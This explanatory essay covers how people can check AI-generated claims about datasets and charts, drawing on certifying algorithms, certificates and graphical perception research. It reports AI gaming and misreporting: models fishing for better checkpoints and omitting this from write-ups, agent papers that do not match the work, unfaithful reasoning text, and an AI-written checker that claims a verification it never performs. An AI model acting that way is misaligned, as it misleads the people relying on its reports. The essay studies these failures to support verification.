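# Human-checkable evidence for AI-generated claims about datasets and charts

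## What has to be checked when an AI makes a claim about data?

Human-checkable evidence is material attached to a claim, such as a receipt stapled to an expense form, that lets a person test the claim with modest effort and without relying on the honesty or skill of whoever made it. Computer scientists have worked on the idea for decades, in certifying algorithms (programs that output a proof with each answer) and in the study of provenance, the record of which data and computations produced a result. It now matters for everyday data analysis because AI systems read a file, write and run code, draw the charts and write up the conclusions, and the person who has to act on those conclusions often cannot repeat the work.

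For *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched people without training in data visualisation use ChatGPT. Two participants asked it how film budgets and earnings had changed over the years. Their line charts had almost the same design but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged the figures for each year's films in one session and added them up in the other. Lee and colleagues count this among the decisions that ChatGPT made without disclosing them.

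A chart of mean film budgets and a chart of total film budgets can show opposite trends and both be correct. The total for a year is the number of films multiplied by their mean budget. Suppose a file lists 10 films for 1990 with a mean budget of $40 million, and 30 films for 2010 with a mean of $30 million (invented figures). The mean has fallen by a quarter, while the total has risen from $400 million to $900 million. This happens whenever the number of films changes in the opposite direction to the mean and by a larger factor. An investor who wants to know what a film costs needs the mean, while someone estimating the size of the industry needs the total and also needs to know whether the file lists every film or only the ones its compilers collected.

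### From raw records to a sentence

A claim such as "film budgets have fallen since 1990" is the last step in a process that starts with raw records, which are then cleaned, used in a computation, and drawn as a chart. The records or any later step, including the wording of the claim, can be wrong even when everything else is right.

The usual failure with raw records is a mistake about what the data mean. A column headed "gross" might hold domestic or worldwide earnings, and a program that adds it up will run without an error either way. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents (language models that plan and carry out a task over many steps) reuse neuroscience data, found mistakes of this type. Agents assumed what a dataset contained without checking the raw data, its documentation or the original analysis code. Few of the failures were simple crashes.

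Cleaning data means deciding which records to keep. When Lee and colleagues gave their participants' opening requests to a second chatbot, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it left out data points without any notice. These included cars with a recorded horsepower of 0, film genres with very few films, and a year with only five entries. Some of these choices are easy to defend, since no working car has zero horsepower, but a reader who doesn't know about them cannot agree or object.

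The film charts went wrong, or at least diverged, at the computation. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) suggests that this is a common weak point. In the failed attempts it analysed, agents had generally found the right tables and columns, but then chose the wrong calculation or did it incorrectly. Such errors are rarely obvious. *Fail Loudly* (2026) counted "silent errors", plausible but wrong outputs with no sign of failure, over 1,054 data-analysis tasks. DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, made 405. RADAR, the paper's own system, checks operations against their inputs and results as they run. It made 289, which is a real improvement but still means a silent error in more than a quarter of the tasks.

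A chart can be unreadable or misleading even when its numbers are correct. In some charts that Lee and colleagues collected, ChatGPT gave different categories the same colour, so readers could not match the marks to the legend. In others it cut off the axis, which makes small differences look large.

The sentence stating the claim then has to be checked against the data and the output. Claude reported on 719 films when the file had 709 rows, and in another session it described a "strong downward slope" beside an empty chart. *DSAEval* (2026), an evaluation of data-science agents, also found final reports that the executed code did not support.

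At this last link, numbers can be misattributed as well as invented. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled by hand 256 numerical claims from research papers written by AI agents. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five gave a number that was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Simply searching the files for the number catches few of these errors, since such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed figures. Correctly attributed numbers can still be combined into a false claim. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives the example of an agent reporting that its method scores 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from a baseline of 52.3. Both scores match the logs, but they come from different versions of the test data, so the claimed gain of 5.8 points has no valid basis.

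Checking an AI's final answer against a known correct one does not show whether the steps behind it were sound, because faulty steps sometimes produce the right answer. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give the example of an analyst who wants to know which region had the highest revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. A system might use total revenue, or include the trial accounts, and still name the right region by luck. They looked for such cases in 100 database questions, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When they asked it directly for a database query, it got 20 answers right, but 11 of those came from queries that failed their checks. Twenty answers is a small sample, and the checks compared each query with a single reference query, so they may have rejected some legitimate alternatives. Even so, a query that is right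 by luck can start giving wrong answers as soon as someone updates the database.

### Producers and bounded checkers

The producer is the AI system that makes a claim and supplies the evidence for it (the literature on proofs calls it the prover). The checker is whoever tests the evidence, either a person (a human checker) or a piece of software (a checking program). A bounded checker has limited time, memory, skill, eyesight or access to the data. Every human checker is bounded, and so are most checking programs.

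Time is the most obvious limit. Qian and Ge show this with their mathematics-test example, in which a reviewer has time either to open five pieces of evidence or to rerun the experiment once. The rerun takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor and confirms the score of 58.1, but it doesn't reveal the mismatched test data. If the report shows the two scores next to the settings that produced them, the reviewer sees the mismatch in about three seconds. The figures are illustrative, but the example shows that the layout of the evidence can matter more than the amount of effort available.

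Working memory limits how much a person can compare at once. Lee and colleagues criticize dashboards that make readers switch between views to find the chart a statement refers to. By the time readers find it, they may have forgotten the exact wording of the claim.

Readers differ greatly in statistical skill. A confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) is useful to a trained analyst but may mean nothing to someone who has never seen one. Readers also differ in eyesight. Many colour-blind readers cannot use a legend that depends on telling red from green, and blind readers cannot use a drawing on a screen.

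Skill can't make up for a lack of access to the data. Patient records are confidential, company accounts are commercially sensitive, and some files are too large to open, so the reader often has only the finished report.

These bounds differ from person to person, so no single piece of evidence suits everybody. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher propose that AI systems deliver each answer with evidence that fits the user's role as a lay user, domain expert or auditor. For example, an auditor with access to the database can rerun a query, but a patient reading a chart on a phone needs a different kind of evidence.

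### Explanation, log, signature and evidence

AI products come with several kinds of supporting material, and people often take one for another.

An explanation is an account in words of how the system reached its answer. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, points to a growing body of evidence that these texts frequently fail to reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. Developers have published too little to settle whether this is true of their own products. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests of this, using different methods, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. Dutta and Moharir give an example from data work, in which a model can write that it excluded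 trial accounts while the query it ran includes them. Even an accurate explanation is useful mainly as a guide to what needs checking, because the analysis it describes may be mistaken. A note saying "I added up the budgets for each year" would have helped the film users a lot, but they would still have needed to check the sums.

A log is a record of what the system ran. It lists the queries, the code, the files it read and the results that came back. A model that writes its own log can invent entries. To prevent this, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that separate software run each tool and issue a receipt. The receipt contains fingerprints of the input and output (short codes that change if the content changes) and a signature made with a secret key that the model cannot access. If the model refers to a tool call that never happened, there will be no valid receipt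 for it. Neither a log nor a receipt establishes whether the recorded computation was the right one. A complete log of either film session could show correct code running correctly. Dutta and Moharir also note that a valid record of the computation does not certify that the underlying data are complete, fair or suitable for the decision.

A cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) builds a system for signing the outputs of AI agents, and states that its checks establish integrity and origin, but not that the content is safe or complies with policy. The same limit appears in the design principles of C2PA, an industry coalition that writes standards for recording where images and other media come from. Software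 that follows the standard checks whether statements about a file belong to that file, have the correct form and are free of tampering, but not whether they are good or bad.

In a stronger form of attestation, a trusted computer can certify that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. This rules out tampering along the way, but the program may still compute totals when the user wanted means.

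Evidence that a claim is true concerns the claim itself, regardless of who made it. For example, to show that the file contains a film with a budget above $200 million, it is enough to give the number of one row listing such a film, which the reader can then check. This type of evidence is called a certificate when it is much easier to check than the claim was to establish.

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that AI agents attach to each action a short cryptographic proof that it satisfies a rule written in formal logic. Others can then check compliance without trusting the agent or repeating its computation. Gabbay also points out that such a proof does not establish whether the rule is the right one. In the film case, a valid proof that the yearly mean fell would not show whether the mean was what the user needed.

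### Checking without trusting the system

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives a recent reason not to rely on an AI's own account of its work. The research group Epoch AI asked two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new technique for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat. Both struggled and began repeating near-identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so picking the best of many runs can make a useless technique look like an improvement. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and for only some of the metrics, while Sol's did not mention them.

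Epoch's researchers excluded the gains from rerunning and adjusted for the slower training that Sol's technique caused. After these corrections, Sol had 15% of the improvement that a recent human-designed method achieves, and Fable 5 had no improvement. A signature on either write-up would have been valid. People had to read through the work to find the problem, which is the labour that the AI was supposed to save.

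The problem appears in more than one experiment, although newer models do better. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems, and an AI judge checked whether each paper matched the work behind it. Six agents failed this check on all fifteen problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed on four. The counts depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and setup, twice as many passed.

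Checking a claim without trusting the system that made it still means trusting something. The aim is to rely on something smaller, or something the checker has better reason to trust. Bowers and Ludäscher illustrate this with a conversation about whether 474,397,531 is a prime number. The AI first answers yes, based on a program it has written, so a sceptic has to trust either the AI or its code. It then supplies a certificate, a handful of numbers from which anyone can confirm the answer by elementary arithmetic. Bowers and Ludäscher suggest using a pocket calculator, but some of the products run to eighteen digits, so a few lines of independent code are more practical. Finally, the AI writes a formal proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the sceptic relies on a checker that many people have audited.

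To check a claim about data, a reader can rely on the source file instead of the AI. A reader who recomputes the mean budget for a single year no longer depends on the AI for that number, but does depend on having the right file. Readers can also rely on a short checking program, which, unlike a large language model, people can read from beginning to end. If the claim is about a pattern visible in a chart, they can rely on their own eyes.

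The last option needs the most care, because looking at a chart is a good check only when the chart is faithful, meaning it shows what is in the data with nothing hidden, added or distorted. Lee and colleagues point out that an AI-made chart is both an output that needs checking and the evidence people use to check the AI's interpretation. They recommend computing a second view of the data separately from the first, and caution that agreement between the two shows consistency, not correctness.

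Qian and Ge see the same difficulty in any evidence that a producer prepares about itself, since the producer can shape it to look convincing, whether or not it intends to deceive. They advise deciding in advance which property is being tested and what counts as evidence for it. The two film users would have had to choose between "the average budget of a film" and "the combined budget of all films" before seeing either trend. A table giving the number of films, the mean budget and the total budget for each year would then have been enough. Anyone can multiply the number of films by the mean for a year or two, compare the result with the total, and see why the trends disagree.

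## Which claims about data have evidence that is easy to check?

A table of film counts, mean budgets and total budgets is good evidence because a reader can check any line with one multiplication. Many claims about data can't be checked that easily. Computer scientists have studied the difference between easy and hard checks for decades, mostly with programs as the checkers, and much of what they found also applies to human readers, who are far slower.

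### Certifying algorithms

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, which the user has to trust. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, which shows that y is correct for x. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011), in *Certifying algorithms*, state the check as a predicate W(x, y, w), a true-or-false condition on all three. They require that it be easy to decide whether W holds, and that there be a simple proof that y is correct whenever it does.

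Suppose a program reports that 12 is the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 60. Anyone can confirm that 12 divides both, but this doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. The program can rule one out by supplying the numbers 3 and −4 as a witness, because 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. Any number that divides 84 and 60 must also divide 3 × 84 − 4 × 60, so it divides 12 and cannot be larger than 12. The user doesn't need to know how the program found 3 and −4, or why such a pair always exists.

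The two demands rule out some evidence that looks reasonable. A full log of the computation meets the first demand but, as McConnell and colleagues point out, not the second, because it does not show that the program is correct. If W is instead just the condition that y is the right answer, no further proof is needed, but deciding whether W holds means solving the problem again. For a claim about data, the reader would have to repeat the whole analysis.

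A check is sound if every false claim fails it, no matter what witness the producer supplies, and complete if every true claim has a witness that passes. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, treat soundness as essential and completeness as desirable, since a checker that rejects every claim is sound but useless. For checkers that make random choices, soundness means that false claims almost always fail.

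Certifying algorithms became a design principle after a bug in the software library LEDA. From 1991, LEDA included a program that tests whether a network is planar, meaning that someone could draw it on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a network that the program had reported as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They needed some days to find the error, and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form its users can easily check. When LEDA's test now reports that a network is non-planar, it also outputs one of two patterns found inside the network. Either five points are all connected to each other, or three points are each connected to the same three others, in both cases along separate routes. A difficult theorem guarantees that every non-planar network contains such a pattern, but to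 check the result users only need the easier fact that nobody can draw either pattern without a crossing.

Checkers tend to be much shorter than the programs they check. LEDA's program for pairing up as many points of a network as possible has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Even so, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, found that a published version of this checker failed to test whether any point belonged to two of the proposed pairs. They rewrote the checker and proved it correct with verification software, which is feasible for such a short program but usually not for the complicated one it checks.

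The checker also has to work from the original input. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a sorting program, where checking that the output is in order is not enough because the program may have lost some entries. Similarly, an AI system that silently drops cars with zero horsepower could supply a valid certificate for its cleaned copy of the file.

### Eight clinics and five kinds of claim

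Suppose an AI system compares waiting times at eight clinics before and after they introduced a new booking system. The figures are invented.

| Clinic | Wait before (days) | Wait after (days) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 |
| B | 35 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 28 |
| D | 28 | 25 |
| E | 25 | 24 |
| F | 20 | 19 |
| G | 15 | 14 |
| H | 12 | 52 |

The system could make several claims about these clinics, and a reader has to go through more evidence for some than for others.

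| Kind of claim | Example | What the reader checks | Could a clinic missing from the table overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one wait more than doubled | 1 row | No |
| Counting | Most waits fell | 5 rows | Only if several are missing |
| Universal | No wait now exceeds 60 days | All 8 rows | Yes |
| Aggregate | The mean wait rose from 25.6 to 27.75 days | All 16 figures, to get the sums 205 and 222 | Yes |
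| Causal | The booking system lengthened the wait at H | No set of rows is enough | More rows would not settle it |

Existence claims are the easiest to check because one example is enough. Clinic H's wait went from 12 days to 52, so that row alone shows that at least one wait more than doubled, and it would still be enough if the table had a million others. If the system reported that *exactly* one wait more than doubled, the reader would also have to check the other seven rows to rule out a second case.

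The size of the certificate for a counting claim depends on the threshold. Five rows prove that most of eight waits fell, and the producer can choose whichever five are easiest to read. With a million clinics, "at least five waits fell" would still take five rows, but "most waits fell" would take 500,001, which is fewer than the full data but more than any person would read.

Checking a universal claim means reading every row, but the producer can make this easier by sorting the rows. To show that every clinic's new wait is below 60 days, it can list the clinics from longest wait to shortest. The reader then needs to check only the top row, where H's wait is 52 days. This works only if the list is in order and contains every clinic. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a certificate for both conditions, in which the producer gives each sorted entry's position in the original list. A 14-line program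 then reads every entry in place of the reader, confirming that the entries are in order, that each one matches the original at the stated position, and that no position occurs twice.

The mean is harder for a human reader to check, because one wrong figure anywhere changes the result. The reader has to add up both columns and divide each sum by eight. Listing the changes makes the pattern easier to follow, since seven waits fell by 23 days in total and one rose by 40, but someone still has to confirm each change. Quicker tests catch some errors. A mean must lie between the smallest and largest values, so a reported mean of 60 days would be impossible, but a reported mean of 35 days would pass this test and still be wrong. Cook (2025) says in *Automation and Validation* that such consistency checks on AI output are necessary but not sufficient, and contrasts them with certificates, which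 establish that a result is correct.

A program that has the file can do all of this easily, and can add up a million waits in well under a second. The size of a certificate matters most when the checker is a person or cannot see the whole file.

A reader can't tell from the table whether it is complete. If the system left out a ninth clinic, the claim about H would still hold, and so would the claim that most waits fell, because five is a majority of nine. The producer could protect the claim about most waits against up to five missing clinics by showing all seven falls. The universal claim would fail if the ninth clinic now had a wait of 75 days. The change in the mean could even reverse direction. If the missing clinic had cut its wait from 60 days to 30, the mean over all nine would have fallen from 29.4 days to 28.

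A reader can't check the causal claim from the table alone, because different events could have produced the same numbers. The booking system may have steered patients towards H, which would explain why the other clinics' waits fell while H's rose. Or H may have lost two doctors that month. To tell these apart, a reader needs other information, such as staffing records or the waits at similar clinics that did not get the new system. It would help even more if the clinics that got the system had been chosen by lottery.

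As with the film budgets, the reader also has to decide what the claim means. "Waits improved" is true if it means that most waits fell, but false if it refers to the mean wait. The median, the midpoint of the eight waits in order, stayed at 26.5 days. Namjoshi and Zuck list as one of their open questions how to certify machine-learning results when the task's specification is imprecise or incomplete.

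### Why absence is hard to prove

The universal claim about the clinics is equivalent to a claim of absence, that the table contains no wait above 60 days. A single row could refute it, but confirming it requires checking every row. This takes little effort with eight rows, but when a claim is about combinations, there can be too many for even a fast computer to check.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether some set of payments adds up to exactly a missing $10,001. If the answer is yes, the evidence is a list of those payments, which the auditor can check by adding them up. If the answer is no, the obvious evidence is a list of every possible set with its total, but 40 payments can form more than a trillion sets. Using the example of routes through a network, Namjoshi and Zuck raise the further problem of how the producer can prove that such a list is complete.

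In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. The auditor's question is in NP. So is the standard example, the question of whether some way of setting variables to true or false makes a logical formula true. A setting that works proves the "yes". If every "no" to this question also had such a certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most complexity theorists think they are not.

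This applies to the worst case, but many individual claims of absence have short proofs. If all 40 payments are even numbers of dollars, no set of them can add up to $10,001. The reader then checks 40 numbers instead of a trillion sets. The witness for 84 and 60 also proves an absence, since it shows that no larger common divisor exists, and so do the two patterns that prove a network non-planar. In each case, a mathematical fact lets the reader confirm that something can't exist by checking the evidence that rules it out. Programs that solve logical formulas often output a step-by-step proof when a formula has no solution, although the proof may be very long.

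Sorting a file can also make absence easy to prove. To show that a file has no patient number 4,417, a producer can point to two neighbouring rows with the numbers 4,416 and 4,419. McConnell and colleagues note that these rows prove only that either the number is absent or the file is out of order. Confirming the order means reading the whole file, but one reading is enough for any number of later questions.

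Data analyses often include absence claims with no such shortcut, such as "No group of patients responded differently to the drug." If the file records 20 yes-or-no characteristics, and a group can require a yes, require a no or ignore each one, there are about 3.5 billion possible groups. An AI system cannot show a reader that it examined them all. It can make the much weaker claim that none of 12 named groups responded differently, and list the results for those 12 so that a person can check it.

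### Certificates for a prediction

AI systems also make claims about cases that are not in the data yet, for instance that a new patient will respond to a drug. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few past cases can prove such a prediction if the true rule connecting cases to outcomes belongs to a known family.

Linear rules are the simplest family. A linear rule multiplies each feature of a case by a fixed weight, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, three patients responded to a drug. They were aged 40, 60 and 50, with blood pressures of 120, 120 and 150 respectively. A new patient is 50 with a blood pressure of 130, which matches the average of the three on both features. Any linear rule therefore gives the new patient a total equal to the average of the other three totals, so if those three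 exceed the threshold, the new patient's total does too. This means every linear rule that is right about the three past patients predicts that the new one will respond. The three records are the certificate, and a reader can check it by computing two averages.

The new case only needs to be some weighted average of the positive cases, which means that it lies within the region they enclose (their convex hull). Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that, with d features, at most d + 1 of those cases are needed to form this average. A prediction from 20 features would therefore need at most 21 records, even if the training file had a million.

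Real files contain mistakes, and Blum and colleagues allow for up to b wrong labels. One way to do this is to supply b + 1 certificates that share no records. With two features and at most one wrong label, two such triangles of past patients around the new one (six records in all) are enough, because one wrong label can spoil only one triangle.

Other families of rules have no short certificates. Blum and colleagues consider a list of n items of which exactly one is positive. To prove that the last item is positive, a producer must show that the other n − 1 are negative, so the prediction amounts to a universal claim.

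The linear result also has limits in practice. A certificate of this kind is a proof only if the true rule is linear, and the d + 1 records cannot establish that. Few medical outcomes follow a linear rule without exception. The new case must also have past cases on every side, which becomes rare as the number of features grows. In one of the paper's examples, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with that number. There will often be no certificate for an unusual patient described by 50 measurements.

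### Asking an AI system for stronger evidence

Several researchers want AI systems to supply certificates routinely. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026) call this certifiable machine learning in *Certificates in AI*. In their scheme, a learning system produces a result and a certificate, and a separate verifier checks it. If the check fails, the verifier looks for a counterexample and sends it back to the learner.

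Bowers and Ludäscher call their broader proposal Trustworthy AI Results (TAIR). It has four principles. First, outside tools or experts must be able to assess an answer without trusting the model that gave it. Second, checking the evidence should be much easier than producing it. Third, users can reject evidence and ask for something stronger. Fourth, the standard of evidence depends on both the reader and the field, with proofs expected in mathematics and structured arguments in law.

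The conversation about the prime number 474,397,531 has four stages. In the first, the AI (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes a program that tries almost 21,800 possible divisors and finds none.

In the second stage the AI supplies a Pratt certificate. To prove that a number N is prime, the AI gives the prime factors of N − 1 and a suitable number a. The checker raises a to the power N − 1 and divides by N, which must leave a remainder of 1. Then, for each prime factor p of N − 1, the checker raises a to the power (N − 1)/p and divides by N again, and the remainder must not be 1. N = 11 is easy to check by hand. The prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, and a = 2 works. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 11 leaves 1, while 2⁵ = 32 leaves 10 and 2² = 4 leaves 4.

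For the large number N, N − 1 = 474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and the AI chose a = 46,305,020. The checker tests five powers of a, one for N − 1 and one for each of the factors 2, 3, 5 and 251. Repeated squaring keeps this below 300 multiplications, each followed by a division to get the remainder. The saving over trying every divisor is much larger for longer numbers.

In the third stage, the user asks why passing these tests makes a number prime. The powers of a must run through N − 1 different remainders before they repeat, and none of these remainders shares a factor with N. If N were not prime, fewer than N − 1 such remainders would exist. The AI explains this in ordinary language, but Bowers and Ludäscher note that such an explanation can still be ambiguous or made up. The fourth stage, the Lean proof, therefore covers this theory as well as the certificate.

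Their other example, a legal dispute, shows how evidence can look stronger than it is. The question was whether a woman who tests hotel websites for accessibility can sue a hotel where she never intended to stay. The AI extracted 40 arguments from 164 pages of legal briefs, along with 92 links showing which arguments attack or support which others. It also wrote a program to check the result. The program confirms that every link connects two existing arguments. It is also supposed to check that the attacks fit the order in which the parties filed their briefs, but that part of the code looks up the two briefs, compares nothing and prints "Temporal consistency verified". Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code and decide whether they can trust it. This program is short enough for a careful reader to spot the gap, but any checking program written by whoever produced the claim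 deserves as much suspicion as the claim itself.

Bowers and Ludäscher have not tested TAIR with users, and their vision paper leaves building and evaluating the system to future work. It is unclear how many everyday questions about data have evidence as easy to check as a Pratt certificate. The question "Is any wait above 50 days?" has such evidence when the answer is yes. For the mean of a long column, a producer can usually offer nothing better than a short program and access to the file.

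### Where mathematical proof stops

Lean gives a sceptic very strong grounds for accepting that 474,397,531 is prime, because it checks every step of a proof that starts from definitions and axioms. A proof of a claim about clinics would also need measurements as premises. Lean could confirm that the eight new waits add up to 222 and that their mean is 27.75, and even that a program computes means correctly for every possible table. But if a clerk typed 52 for clinic H when the true wait was 12 days, the true mean after the change would be 22.75 days, lower than before, and no wait would have doubled. The row for H and both sums would still pass every check described here, because each check takes the table as given. Finding the mistake requires evidence about where the figures came from, such as H's own appointment records.

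## What can people reliably see in a chart?

An AI-made report on the eight clinics would probably replace the table with a chart that has two bars for each clinic, showing the wait before and after the new booking system. Readers could find the wait that more than doubled much faster than in the table, because clinic H's second bar is far taller than all the others. But they would find it harder to check that clinic E's wait fell from 25 days to 24, because its two bars are almost the same height.

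Researchers use the term "graphical perception" for reading values from a chart. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with a few plain shapes, which show how well people can read values under good conditions. People may do worse with a crowded dashboard.

### What stands out at once

One red dot among blue ones seems to stand out immediately, however many blue ones there are. Psychologists call this pop-out. According to Feature Integration Theory, a standard account of the effect, people register basic features such as colour across the whole display at once, but have to search item by item for a combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles.

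*Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested pop-out online with 105 people. Participants saw 20 shapes for a tenth of a second and said whether one was different. Half the displays had an odd one out. When it differed in size, people answered correctly 91.7% of the time, and they were nearly as accurate when it differed in hue. Accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower for lightness than for hue. Differences in length were only moderately easy to spot, and people did little better than guessing when they had to find a hexagon among circles.

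These conditions favoured the participants. They knew which feature to watch, the other 19 shapes were identical, and the odd one differed by half the full range. Lee, Park and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound. Even so, participants got about one in twelve of the size answers wrong. A human checker can look for longer than a tenth of a second, but the marks in real charts are rarely so uniform.

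Pop-out also depends on how a mark looks, which may not match the property in the claim. Clinic H stands out because its new wait of 52 days is far above the next-highest bar, at 40. If H's wait had risen from 12 days to 38, the wait would still have more than tripled, but its bar would be shorter than clinic A's first one and easy to overlook. If the producer coloured H's bars red, the reader would know where to look but would still have to compare the two bars.

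People also see marks in groups before they compare values. Marks seem to belong together when they are close to each other, share a colour or shape, or are connected by a line. If each clinic's two bars stand side by side, readers naturally compare before with after, which is the comparison needed to check the claim "most waits fell". If all the earlier waits are on the left and all the later ones on the right, readers naturally compare the clinics with each other, and have to look back and forth across the chart eight times to check the same claim. Grouping can also hide a division in the data. Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2024) show a network whose two parts meet at a single point, and arranging all its points in a circle makes it look like one connected ring.

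### Comparing items one at a time

After the first glance, checking becomes slow. To confirm that most waits fell, a reader compares two bars, remembers the result and moves on to the next clinic. Ellemose and Elmqvist (2025), in *Eye of the Beholder*, cite Halford and colleagues' finding that people can process only four variables at once before their performance drops to chance. A claim such as "the new system shortened waits for older patients at small clinics" already links four variables (the system, age, clinic size and the wait). Readers can still check such a claim in pieces, for instance with one chart for small clinics and another for large ones, but few could check it from a single chart that shows everything.

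Legends also make more work for the reader. On a chart with eight coloured lines, the reader has to find a clinic's name in the legend, remember its colour and look for the matching line. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (2026) cites an experiment with coloured scatterplots in which accuracy fell as the number of categories rose. Writing each clinic's name next to its line makes the legend unnecessary.

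Unfamiliar charts are slow to read for a related reason. Ellemose and Elmqvist describe the psychologist Steven Pinker's principle that a chart takes more time and memory when viewers have to work out its conventions instead of recognising them. A clever new type of chart may therefore take more effort to read than several ordinary ones.

### Reading values from position, length, angle and area

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, asked which kinds of visual judgement bring people closest to the true numbers. Drawing on psychological theory, earlier experiments and their own trials, they proposed this order, from most to least accurate:

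1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along separate scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

A dot plot relies on position along a common scale, a pie chart mainly on angle, and a bubble chart on area. Cleveland and McGill's ranking of visual judgements by accuracy was a hypothesis, and their experiments tested only parts of it. A later paper, *An experiment in graphical perception*, measured six of the judgements and found position the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. The distance between the two objects being compared also affected accuracy, which is a reason to put bars side by side if readers need to compare them.

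In most of these experiments, people see two marked values and estimate what percentage the smaller is of the larger. For clinic A, where the wait fell from 40 days to 30, the answer is 75%. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated Cleveland and McGill's experiment online and added pie and bubble charts. They used ten charts for each of seven kinds of judgement, with about 50 people judging each chart. People again judged position more accurately than length, and they judged angle more accurately than area. They judged angle no less accurately than length, although theory suggested they would do worse with angle.

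Before estimating the percentage, participants had to say which of the two values was smaller. Only 14 of 3,481 answers (0.4%) were wrong. People are evidently far better at seeing which of two marks is smaller than at judging by how much. However, the smaller value in Cleveland and McGill's original charts was never more than about 83% of the larger, and Heer and Bostock copied those values as closely as they could. Of the seven clinics where waits fell, only A is within that range. At clinic E, the new wait is 96% of the old one. To confirm that most waits fell, a reader needs to see a fall at five clinics, and at least one of them must be E, F or G, where the wait fell by one day. If the chart is 300 pixels high and covers 0 to 60 days, one day is five pixels. Printing the numbers on the bars, or plotting the change at each clinic, would make this much easier to check.

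Checkers also need to understand the question. When Heer and Bostock ran a pilot without first testing whether people understood the instructions, more than 10% of the responses were unusable.

In *The Risks of Ranking* (Davis, Pu and colleagues, 2022), 109 people each made 1,200 judgements using bar, stacked bar, pie and bubble charts. Each chart showed five values in plain black and white. The median error was around 5 percentage points for every chart type, but about 1.5% of errors were larger than 35 points.

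For clinic A, an error of 5 points means answering 70% or 80% instead of 75%. A reader with that accuracy can confirm that the wait fell by roughly a quarter, but can't tell a fall of 25% from one of 28%. Cleveland and McGill agreed that tables would be better if the only aim were to convey exact numbers. In their view, the advantage of a chart is that it lets people see patterns.

Bar charts beat pie, stacked bar and bubble charts by about 2 points on average. Differences between people were just as large, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of roughly 1.5 to 3 points. Davis and colleagues estimate that only about 22% of people share the average ranking of the four types. Bars are the best type for about three-quarters of people, which makes them a sensible default, but some people do much worse than average on one particular type. A producer who knows only the averages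 cannot tell which readers these are.

Errors in judging area are more predictable. Lee, Park and colleagues showed people a single square and asked how much of the largest possible area it filled. The answers fit a curve in which the judged share is the true share raised to the power 0.424, so a square that fills a quarter of the maximum would look as if it fills about 56%. People may be judging the square's width instead of its area, since a square with a quarter of the area has half the width. Heer and Bostock found a hint of the same habit when they asked people to compare rectangles, because people made the largest errors when comparing two squares. In a bubble chart, small values may therefore look larger than they are.

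The traditional ranking depends partly on what else is in the chart. Lee, Park and colleagues found that people judged the tilt of a single line about as accurately as the position of a point, even though they tend to read pie charts, which use angles, poorly. The researchers suggest that the areas and arcs of a pie chart distract people from its angles. When they varied the size of a shape while people judged its tilt, the typical error rose from about 9% of the range to 27%, about what random guessing would give. (These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scale.) Part of this increase may come from the experiment's use of filled squares to show area, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

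*Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* summarises Zeng and Battle's review of 59 papers, which found that position consistently supports accurate judgements, while results for colour, size and shape vary with the task and context. Some researchers doubt that more experiments of this kind will help. The full title of *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) calls for the field to stop running them and start modelling charts as whole images.

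### Drawings that mislead careful readers

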